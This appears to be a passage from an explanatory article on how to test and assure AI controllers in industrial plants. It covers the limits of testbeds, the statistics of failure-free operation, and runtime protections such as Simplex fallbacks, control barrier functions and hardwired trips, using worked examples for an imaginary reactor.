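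A small water company is unlikely to build anything like SWaT, but it could rent time there, since iTrust accepts bookings from companies and public agencies and offers remote access. SPHERE's organisers want small security and privacy businesses to test their products on it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has platforms that represent a hydroelectric dam, a water-treatment system and a seaport. Simple equipment can also be useful for learning and early tests. For example, the Indian Institute of Science built an industrial security testbed around one small robot and a controller made from open-source parts.

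The European Union and its member states partly fund AI testing facilities in several sectors. AI-MATTERS, the network for manufacturing, started in 2023 with five years of planned funding and helps companies try out AI and robotics on real production equipment. Small firms will be most affected by what happens to these services when the initial funding ends, because they are the least able to pay the full price.

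A company that rents a test facility still needs to run tests at its own plant, because each plant has its own gateway settings, network and operators. A supplier can run the process simulation once and share the results with many customers. For a small company, a sensible minimum might be to replay its own records, connect a spare PLC to the supplier's simulator, and run the system in shadow mode behind a data diode for a period.

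## How far do test results carry over to a real plant?

After the seven stages of testing, the owner of the imaginary reactor has results from a simulator, a hardware rig, a heated water vessel and a live plant with the AI's outputs disconnected. The AI did not control the reactor itself in any of these tests. Anyone who argues from the results that the reactor is safe is also claiming that the tests resemble the plant closely enough, and that claim needs its own evidence.

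### The weakest-link rule

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a way to judge test evidence. It defines a sandbox as any bounded, monitored test environment, from a simulator to a supervised field trial. An assessor first states a claim about the real system, then grades the tests on fifteen dimensions as strong, moderate, weak or absent. A strong grade requires documented measurements and records that others can review. Moderate evidence is plausible but not fully validated, and weak evidence is partial or has little connection to what matters most in the plant. If there is too little information to assign a grade, the assessor treats the evidence as absent.

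The assessor then identifies the necessary dimensions, meaning those whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument. If Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions for claim D, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d, the tests can support the claim no more strongly than

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

Suppose the reactor's owner claims that the contents will stay below 190 °C even if the AI's temperature reading freezes. The grades below are invented, and a dash marks a dimension that this claim does not need.

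| Dimension | Question about the reactor's tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Do the simulated readings behave like the plant's, including their noise? | Strong |
| Controllability | Can testers choose when a reading freezes and for how long? | Strong |
| Observability | Do the logs contain the true temperature as well as the reading? | Strong |
| Containment | Do test commands stay away from the live plant? | – |
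| Reproducibility | Does a repeated run give the same result? | Strong |
| Scenario portability | Does a test written for one simulator work the same way in another? | – |
| Timing fidelity | Do delays and deadlines match the plant's? | Strong |
| Network realism | Does the rig carry the plant's traffic? | Moderate |
| Actuator and plant realism | Do the valve and the reaction behave as they really do? | Moderate |
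| Hardware and software integration | Do the tests include the real PLC and gateway software? | Strong |
| Sim-to-real transfer | Has anyone compared the results with the real reactor's behaviour? | Weak |
| Attack and fault injection | Can testers introduce the faults that the claim covers? | Strong |
| Scalability | Can they run enough tests? | Strong |
| Openness and auditability | Can outsiders inspect the code, settings and logs? | – |
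| Governance records | Do records show who approved the tests and what risks remain? | – |

The claim gets only a weak grade because nobody has compared the tests with the real reactor. Running all 2,400 combinations instead of 80 would not raise the grade, but a small experiment in the plant might. For example, the operators could cut the coolant flow from 100 litres a minute to 95 for 20 minutes, which should warm the contents by 1 °C, and compare the result with the simulator's prediction. If they match, the grade for transfer might rise to moderate. Three dimensions would then share moderate as the lowest grade, and all three would have to improve before the claim could become strong.

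This gap is common. Singh and colleagues graded families of test environments against the deployment claims typically made in their fields. No family was strong in sensing, plant realism or transfer.

One worked example considers the claim that a detector that performs well on SWaT, a small water-treatment testbed in Singapore, will protect a different water plant. SWaT has real controllers and instruments, researchers archive its process data, and the attacks stay inside the testbed, so observability, containment and network realism are all strong. But SWaT's attacks may not represent the other plant's network layout or the access an intruder would have there. Attack injection and transfer are therefore weak, which makes the claim weak too. If the measurements and labels are sound, the same data could strongly support a narrower claim about how the detector performed on SWaT against the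 recorded attacks.

The rule depends heavily on judgement. Singh and colleagues assigned their grades from published sources, and their worked examples involve no new experiments. Choosing which dimensions are necessary also takes judgement and can change the grade. If the reactor's owner left out transfer, the claim's grade would rise from weak to moderate. Singh and colleagues do not let an assessor drop a dimension for having an inconvenient grade, but when no standard specifies the necessary dimensions, the assessor has to justify the selection.

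The result is also a grade, not a probability, so the owner cannot use it to calculate how often the reactor will reach 220 °C. A claim with one weak dimension gets the same grade as a claim with eight weak dimensions. Even strong grades on every dimension do not prove a claim, because parts that are sound separately can fail in combination. Singh and colleagues give the example of an accurate plant model connected to the wrong clock. The rule is most useful for deciding what to measure next.

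### Moving a detector or controller to another site

A weak grade for transfer does not show how much performance a system would lose at a new site. Most of the available measurements of this loss come from tests of intrusion and anomaly detectors, which look for signs of an attack or unusual behaviour in a plant's data.

Wang (2026), in *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained detectors on data from a natural gas control system and tested them on a water storage system, then did the reverse. The test attacks were of a different type from the training attacks. Five ordinary methods averaged between 33% and 52% accuracy, where random guessing would score about 50%. Wang's method, which also learned from unlabelled data from the system it was tested on, reached 84%. All six methods were more accurate when trained on gas and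 tested on water than the reverse, so success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other.

Even 84% may be too low for an alarm. If the detector misjudged 16% of normal readings and made one judgement a minute, it would raise about 230 false alarms a day. The study also covered only two systems and four transfer tasks.

*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports results that look much better. Its small detector was trained on SWaT and applied without retraining to WADI, the water-distribution testbed at the same research centre. The detector's accuracy was 94.9%, and its precision, the share of alarms that are real, was 97.4%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of attacks detected), was 0.957 out of 1.

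These scores are hard to interpret. Attacks make up 5.8% of WADI's test data, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 94.2% accurate. The three published scores are consistent only if about 60% of the samples were attacks, or if the precision and F1 score are averages over normal and attack samples. Averaged that way, the F1 score of a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 0.91. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector would recognise attacks at another plant.

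Other studies train the same method afresh on each testbed, which should be easier than moving a trained model, but performance still tends to fall. The method in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.83 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI, which was still the best WADI score of the methods compared. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, describes a systematic drop from SWaT to WADI. For a detector called LSTM-CUSUM, recall stayed near 70%, but precision fell from 91% to 61%, so about four in ten of its alarms on WADI were false.

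Most evidence on controllers comes from changing the test conditions rather than moving a controller between plants. In the CALF experiment described earlier, for example, ordinary Wi-Fi reduced a controller's score by about two-thirds. Plant owners could copy a method from robotics called SIMPLER. As Singh and colleagues describe it, SIMPLER compares control policies on paired real and simulated tasks and checks whether the simulator ranks them in the same order as the real tests. A simulator that passes this check can help an owner choose between two AI controllers even if its temperatures are a few degrees off, but it cannot show that the better controller keeps the reactor below 190 °C.

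### Flaws in the datasets

So many studies use SWaT and WADI that the peculiarities of these datasets affect much of the field. Attacks make up 12.1% of SWaT's test data, 5.8% of WADI's and 4.0% of the data from HAI, a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with a simulated power system. Attacks should be far rarer in a working plant. The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 70% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, which is roughly how LSTM-CUSUM performed on SWaT.

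| Data | Share of readings during an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.1% | 91% |
| WADI | 5.8% | 81% |
| HAI | 4.0% | 74% |
| A plant with under an hour of attacks a year | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The detector behaves the same way in every row. The lower share of attacks would explain only about a third of LSTM-CUSUM's fall in precision on WADI. At the plant in the last row, more than 99% of the detector's alarms would be false. A published precision figure is therefore a poor guide to precision at a real plant unless attacks are about as common there as in the test.

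WADI also has only 15 attack segments, and in three of them the changes are smaller than the normal noise in the readings. If a detector caught 12 of the 15, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate on similar attacks would be about 52% to 96%.

Alqahtani and Hammoudeh found no standard benchmark for industrial security, few modern attack scenarios and too little data from real operations. Their table has 22 entries for industrial datasets with labelled attacks, of which 14 come from physical equipment, 5 from simulations and 3 from a mixture. The physical equipment is usually a laboratory testbed, not a working plant. They also report that researchers still widely use DARPA 1998, a simulation of a military computer network, as a baseline. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that no type of detector is best everywhere and that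 results from different papers are hard to compare.

### What failure-free hours can prove

An owner could avoid the problem of transfer by collecting evidence at the plant itself, but this can take an impractically long time. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

With no failures in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, the rule used in earlier sections. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, this means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

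The table applies the rule to the highest failure rate allowed at each safety integrity level, for functions that act continuously.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years |

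If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 4.7, so showing a failure rate below one per million hours would take about 540 years of testing.

Functions that act only on demand are easier to test, because testers can create the demands. Showing that the reactor's trip fails less than once in 100 demands takes about 300 tests without a failure. At two hours each, the tests take 25 days.

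Two papers from 1993 described this limit for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Fixing bugs during testing did not solve the problem. In one experimental program, if the failure rate kept following the same trend as testers removed bugs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

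Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, they calculated the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of surviving as long again is therefore one half. The ENEOS plant went four years without model-related problems, so the formula gives it an 80% chance of one more such year, but only a 17% chance of another twenty. This calculation uses only that record. Engineers who know how the system works may have good reasons for more confidence, but their argument then depends on those reasons as well as the record.

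According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why the true bound is often weaker

The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same, that failures are independent and that test conditions match those in use. All three assumptions can easily fail in a plant with AI.

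An update can make earlier evidence irrelevant. If the owner retrains the reactor's AI every month and counts only the current version's record, n never exceeds about 730 hours. Even if the AI runs for decades without a failure, the bound never falls below 0.4% per hour, or one failure every ten days. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair needs new evidence, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

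Failures may also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after road conditions suddenly change. In the reactor, an unusual batch of raw material might have the same effect. Suppose testing covers 300 batches of ten hours each, and the AI either handles a whole batch correctly or fails throughout it. The 3,000 hours then count as only 300 independent trials, so the bound is 1% of batches instead of 0.1% of hours. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

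Unrepresentative test conditions can weaken the results even more. Suppose the AI runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, but uses the alternative raw material for only 100 of them. The overall bound on the failure rate is 0.03% per hour, but the bound for the alternative material is 3%. If that material's share then rises from 1% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the overall bound rises to 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% per hour, forty times as high, even though the AI has not failed.

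Poor records weaken the evidence further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that failure logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can give dangerously optimistic results, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. If the reactor's AI raises the coolant flow and the temperature stays safe, the log does not show whether the extra coolant was necessary. To find out, someone has to simulate what would have happened without it.

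### Faster tests and rare-event simulation

Testers can collect more evidence by running tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this testing would take for their one-in-a-billion requirement if each test took 0.1 seconds.

| How often the software receives an input in use | Expected test time until a failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.1 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
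| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |

Slow processes need far fewer tests because their software makes fewer decisions. But Butler and Finelli warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to check that each answer is correct. Their calculation treats every test as independent. The reactor's temperature, however, depends on many earlier decisions, so unrelated inputs would miss problems that build up slowly, such as the frozen reading.

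Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in a simulation, then corrects for this in the result. Suppose a reading freezes in one of every 10,000 real runs, but in half of the simulated ones. Each simulated failure with a frozen reading then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. If 50 of 1,000 simulated runs fail this way, the estimated failure probability is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001 per run.

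Ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 runs to produce one such failure. The estimated failure rate depends on the owner's figure for how often readings freeze in the plant. If they actually freeze ten times as often, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulated runs will not correct it. The simulator must also be accurate at high temperatures, where there are few plant records to check it against.

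### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Another approach is to also use evidence from before the test, such as design reviews, proofs or experience with similar systems. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then updates it with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of a full distribution.

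Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". It then uses the least favourable prior that is consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* derives the result for self-driving cars. Applied to hours instead of miles, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a limit p, after n hours without a failure, is at least about

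θ e^(−εn) / (θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn)),

where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than ε, and p is larger than ε. The least favourable prior puts all the belief on two rates, ε if the system meets its goal and just above p if it does not. The formula therefore compares how well these two rates explain the clean record.

Suppose the reactor's owner wants to be 95% confident that the AI fails no more than once in a million hours, and the AI's designers aimed for once in 100 million hours.

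| Prior confidence that the AI meets the designers' goal | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 590 years |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 340 years |
| 90% | 750,000 | 86 years |
| 95% | None | None |

An owner who starts with 95% confidence needs no testing, so the argument depends entirely on how that confidence arose. Prior confidence also affected how much testing self-driving cars needed. Showing that they were as safe as human drivers required 275 million miles without a fatality by the classical method, 69 million with strong prior confidence and 476 million with weak prior confidence. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the designers' goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

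Strong prior confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its earlier projects. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% would require eight successes out of eight. But a project counts as a success only if its system actually met its reliability goal, and confirming that would take a very long record. They also pointed out that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two software products were.

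Starting with little confidence in the software can greatly increase the testing required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares a conventional prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely with conservative priors based on only part of that information. Reaching 99% confidence that software would handle its next 46 demands correctly took 4,602 successes in a row with the conventional prior and 46,861 with one of the conservative priors. With some conservative priors, no number of successes after a single failure would be enough.

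The same approach can give partial credit for evidence from another site. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example in which a self-driving car has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old setting raises confidence in its safety from 0.844 to about 0.899. Further evidence from the old setting would add almost nothing. The calculation assumes strong prior confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. For a plant, an engineer would have to justify that assumption by comparing the two sites' equipment, raw materials and networks.

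### Many units and gradual deployment

A supplier with 1,000 identical units in service can accumulate three million operating hours in about four months. Those hours can be pooled only if the units run the same version of the software, they fail independently, and their owners report every failure. Failures caused by a bad shared update would not be independent.

A combined record may also be weak evidence about an unusual plant. If 1% of the units have the same gateway settings as the reactor, they contribute only 30,000 of the three million hours. The bound for that group is one failure in 10,000 hours, a hundred times weaker than the whole fleet's. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of the same operating system varied greatly between sites.

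Gradual deployment lets the owner start with a smaller safety claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made more than 62 million flights. A test programme might include only about 1,000 flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the aircraft's whole working life. Those flights can support a claim about a small fleet's first six months, and each safe period then provides evidence for a claim about a longer period with more aircraft.

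If the reactor's AI ran for 1,000 hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give it a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without failure, but only about a 10% chance of running another year. The owner could therefore approve short periods of AI control at first, and longer ones as the failure-free record grows. This approach assumes that the AI and its operating conditions stay much the same, and that staff notice every failure. The AI could still fail during an early period, so the approach is acceptable only if something other than the AI can keep the reactor below 220 °C.

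## How does independent protection change what tests must show?

Suppose the owner of the imaginary reactor accepts one AI-caused hazard in 1,000 years. Showing from operation alone that the AI meets this target would take 3,000 years without a failure. The owner can instead accept that the AI will sometimes be wrong and use a simpler mechanism to keep the contents below 220 °C. The safety claim then depends mainly on that mechanism, and the AI only has to avoid triggering it too often.

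The table shows how much this helps if the trip fails on one demand in 200 and the PLC also enforces a minimum coolant flow, a limit that fails to block one dangerous setpoint in 100.

| Protection between the AI and the hazard | Dangerous setpoints the AI may send | Failure-free running needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| Trip | 1 in 5 years | 15 years |
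| Flow limit and trip | 20 a year | 8 weeks |

The protection needs its own evidence, about 600 successful tests of the trip and 300 of the flow limit, but testers can create the conditions that trigger them at any time. The table also assumes that the trip and the flow limit fail independently of each other and of whatever misled the AI. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, weak evidence for this independence would make the whole claim weak.

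Training the AI to respect a limit is no substitute for independent protection. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) describes a simulated reactor, based on a real incident, that must stay below 480 K (207 °C). Each breach added a penalty of 100,000 to the quantity the algorithm was trained to minimise, but the reactor still exceeded the limit at least once in each of the two training trials.

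### The hardwired trip

In the reactor's trip, a dedicated temperature sensor sends its signal along its own wire to a simple logic unit. If the temperature exceeds 200 °C, the unit cuts the current that holds the feed valve open, and a spring closes the valve, which stops the reaction. A loss of power also closes the valve.

The trip takes no input from the AI, so its test results remain valid when the owner retrains the model. But the trip acts late and stops production. Runtime assurance adds a trusted mechanism that intervenes earlier and keeps the plant running. Zheng and colleagues explain that it limits the AI's authority rather than trying to verify the AI itself.

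### Simplex: switching to a verified fallback

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: an advanced controller, a simple, safe fallback controller, and a checker that decides which controller is in charge.

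In the reactor, the AI is the advanced controller and the fallback is a PLC program that opens the coolant valve fully. Every minute, the checker calculates whether full cooling could still keep the contents below 200 °C if the AI stayed in control for one more minute. If not, it switches to the fallback immediately. It returns control to the AI only when the temperature is well below the switching point, for example at 182 °C, because otherwise control could switch back and forth between the two.

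The checker must know the states from which the fallback can recover, and engineers usually calculate these from a model. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested such a calculation on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They proved two fallback controllers safe in a mathematical model, then injected faults that reversed the main controller's steering. The table gives the largest distance from the path in any test.

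| How far ahead the checker looks | Simulation with the proof's own equations | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.98 m | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | – | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | – | 0.89 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Looking one step ahead was enough in 4,000 runs of the idealised simulation, but on the real robot it failed with every fallback arrangement. The more realistic simulation suggested that looking half a second ahead would be enough. On the robot, half a second worked with either fallback alone, but the version that could switch between the two broke the limit three times in 43 interventions. At 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

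A proof about a fallback is only as good as the model behind it, so the fallback also needs tests on the real equipment. Those tests are much easier than testing the AI, because the fallback is simple and testers can trigger it on purpose.

### A control barrier function on the reactor

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely. A safety filter changes each command only as much as necessary, often by using a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

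dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. (The general form allows other increasing functions of h.) The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

For the reactor, let h = 190 − T, where T is the temperature in °C. If the reaction needs 100 litres of coolant a minute and the flow is u, the contents warm by (100 − u)/100 °C a minute, so dh/dt = (u − 100)/100. With α = 0.05 per minute, the inequality becomes

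u ≥ 100 − 5 (190 − T).

| Temperature | Margin h | Lowest flow the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 10 | 50 litres a minute |
| 182 °C | 8 | 60 |
| 186 °C | 4 | 80 |
| 190 °C | 0 | 100 |
| 194 °C | −4 | 120 |

Suppose the contents start at 180 °C and the AI keeps requesting 60 litres a minute. The filter allows this for five minutes, until the contents reach 182 °C. It then raises the flow just enough to satisfy the inequality, and the margin below 190 °C shrinks as 8e^(−0.05t), where t is the time in minutes since the filter began raising the flow. After another hour the temperature is 189.6 °C, and it never reaches 190 °C.

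The result depends on the figure of 100 litres a minute. If the feed rises and the reaction needs 120 litres a minute, the temperature settles at 194 °C, the point at which the filter requires that flow. Ames and colleagues note that the inequality also pushes a system back towards safety after noise or a modelling error carries it over the limit, which is why the temperature exceeds the limit by only 4 °C. A frozen reading is worse, because a filter stuck at 176 °C allows any flow down to 30, and the AI's 60 passes unchanged while the reactor overheats.

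Filters can also disturb normal control. Jäger and colleagues warn that a filter may switch on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out valves. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter can keep a system within its limits but prevent it from settling at its target, even if the original controller would have brought it there.

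### Four conditions and how to test them

According to *Physical AI* (2026), the guarantees of runtime assurance depend on the plant model, the measurements, the region from which the fallback can recover, and the checker and fallback acting on time. In a networked plant, these dependencies lead to four conditions.

| Condition | How a network can break it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The protection has its own sensors | One gateway carries its reading and the AI's | Freeze the AI's reading at the gateway and let the true temperature rise |
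| There is enough time to act | A delayed reading or command uses up the margin | Add the longest recorded delay to the fastest possible temperature rise |
| Its path to the valve avoids the failed link | The fallback command needs the same switch as the AI | Cut the link, crash the server and stall it, in separate tests |
| The fallback works from the current state | The checker's picture of the plant is out of date | Start the fallback from the worst allowed states |

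Two copies of the same checker are not enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies can share design faults and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. In digital nuclear controls, software faults present in every identical copy are the main common-cause concern, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work. Testers should disconnect the checker's own sensor and confirm that the fallback starts.

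Suppose the checker takes two minutes to confirm a reading and the valve takes one minute to open. The contents can gain 3 °C in that time, so the checker must switch by 197 °C to keep them below the trip at 200 °C. If its command crosses a network that can fail for ten minutes, it must switch by 187 °C. When the fallback is a person, as in *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026), that person's response time counts too.

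*Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) measured how delay affects a barrier check. A simulated robot arm had to avoid two obstacles while a remote computer planned its movements. The check ran beside the robot, in the remote planner, or in both, with 50 runs of each case.

| Total delay | Safe runs, local check | Safe runs, remote check | Safe runs, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, all predictable | 98% | 92% | 100% |
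| 150 ms, up to 50 ms unpredictable | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 300 ms, all predictable | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| 300 ms, up to 50 ms unpredictable | 100% | 64% | 100% |

The remote check became less safe as the delay grew because it had to predict where the arm would be. The local check used fresh measurements but predicted only one step ahead, so it corrected late and abruptly. In its median run, the arm came within about 0.02 mm of the safety boundary. For a plant, this favours a check beside the equipment, with a remote one as an addition. The arm moves much faster than the reactor's temperature changes, so the percentages do not apply to the reactor.

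*Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) notes that earlier safety analyses of delayed systems generally ignored lost messages. Safety message protocols detect a loss but cannot deliver the missing command, so the fallback has to run on the plant's side of the link. *Physical AI* describes a remote controller whose authority expires unless it is renewed, and a local fallback that starts by the time it expires. In *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026), the control loop runs entirely inside the factory, and the cloud copy catches up after an outage.

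Crashing, stalling and disconnecting the server are different tests. A crashed server sends nothing. A stalled server may keep its connection open, in which case a PLC that checks only the connection never starts the fallback. A disconnected server keeps calculating and may send a queue of old setpoints when the link returns.

Falling back to full cooling will not work if the coolant pump has failed, so the reactor still needs a trip that stops the reaction. Temperature alone may not show whether a fallback will work. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) calculated which states of a simulated cooled reactor a controller could keep within limits indefinitely. These states covered the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the permitted concentration range. A checker that reads only the temperature could therefore switch to the fallback too late when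 a lot of unreacted material has built up.

A fallback that rarely runs can also fail unnoticed. Suppose its valve sticks about once in 50 years. A fault that occurs at a random time between tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so with yearly tests the fallback is unavailable for 0.02 × ½ = 1% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.08%. Each test should move the valve and measure the flow, because checking only whether the PLC sent the command would miss a stuck valve.

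### Checking a command again when it is carried out

Some AI commands take effect only after a delay, during which the plant can change. A language model may need a second to produce a command, and an operator may take minutes to approve it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, October 2026) examines where to make the last check on such commands.

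In one example, an AI decides to restart a conveyor, and a worker then pauses the line to clear a jam. Each command in the system records when the AI made the decision, how long it remains valid and what it assumes, such as "the line is running". The plant's operator can add conditions the AI cannot remove. Software called XAIR rechecks everything just before it releases the command.

XAIR reads a copy of the plant's state that lags slightly behind the controller, so the researchers compared three ways for the controller to handle a released command. It can obey without further checks. It can check the stated conditions itself in the same cycle in which it acts. Or it can compare version numbers, which increase whenever the relevant state changes, and act only if they haven't changed since XAIR checked.

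| What the controller does | Commands that acted on a paused line | Commands that acted after a pause had come and gone |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Checks the conditions | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Compares versions | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

In the last column, the line was running again when the command arrived, so a check of the conditions found nothing wrong. The plant decides whether the conveyor should then start, but someone may have opened a guard door during the pause.

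The zeros follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues say. The 567 depends on when they injected the pauses. The length of the gap is a more useful measurement. On their main test system, XAIR's check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after a command was submitted. Over a wide-area link, it missed at least half of those made from 160 milliseconds up to 200, the longest time tested.

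Version numbers can also block valid commands. When one number covered everything in the controller, including three unrelated values that changed 300 times a second in total, no valid commands ran. When it covered only the line's state, the controller rejected none of the 800 valid commands. In the reactor, a number that changed with every temperature reading would block almost every setpoint, so it should cover only state such as the feed valve's position. The controller can do this only for state it owns, so a gap remains if another PLC controls the feed valve.

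A failed check must not hold back a stop command, however, so XAIR releases stop commands without a second check and cancels earlier commands to the same machine. The cancellation reduced the number of restart commands sent after the stop from 238 of 330 to none. Emergency stops use a separate path that does not go through XAIR.

The gap probably matters most for commands that wait a long time. In one factory's production log, a machine's state changed within an hour of a decision in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on when the decisions were made. The experiments used software controllers with no physical outputs and assumed that the command sender may be faulty but is not malicious. The check confirms only the stated assumptions, so a setpoint of 60 litres a minute passes if nobody has written down that the reactor needs 100.

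### When stopping is not safe

The spring-closed feed valve reaches its safe state without power, but a walking robot cannot, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains. If an emergency stop cuts the robot's power, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is standing still, which requires its balancing software to keep working.

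Researchers at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell around a two-legged robot that moved small cubes. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety PLC sent the stop command over a wireless link. The researchers could assess everything up to the PLC's command with established methods. In a comparable conventional machine, two switches then cut the power, with a calculated dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In place of those switches, the robot has balancing software running on a computer that is not safety-rated, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

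Stopping also takes time. Sensing, processing and sending the command normally take about a tenth of a second. Reaching a stable stance takes another 0.3 to 1 second, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first and could fall if it stopped too abruptly. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which appears to assume the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the message took the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog timer allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. For a person approaching at the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the light curtain would then have to be about 2 metres from the robot instead of 1.8, and farther still if the robot were walking towards the person.

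The team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. The team has yet to test how stopping distance varies with speed.

Data centre cooling also cannot simply be switched off, because the servers keep producing heat. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. The local control system checked each command against its own limits. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then took over smoothly. Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, but gave no figures for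 how often the fallback took over or how well it worked.

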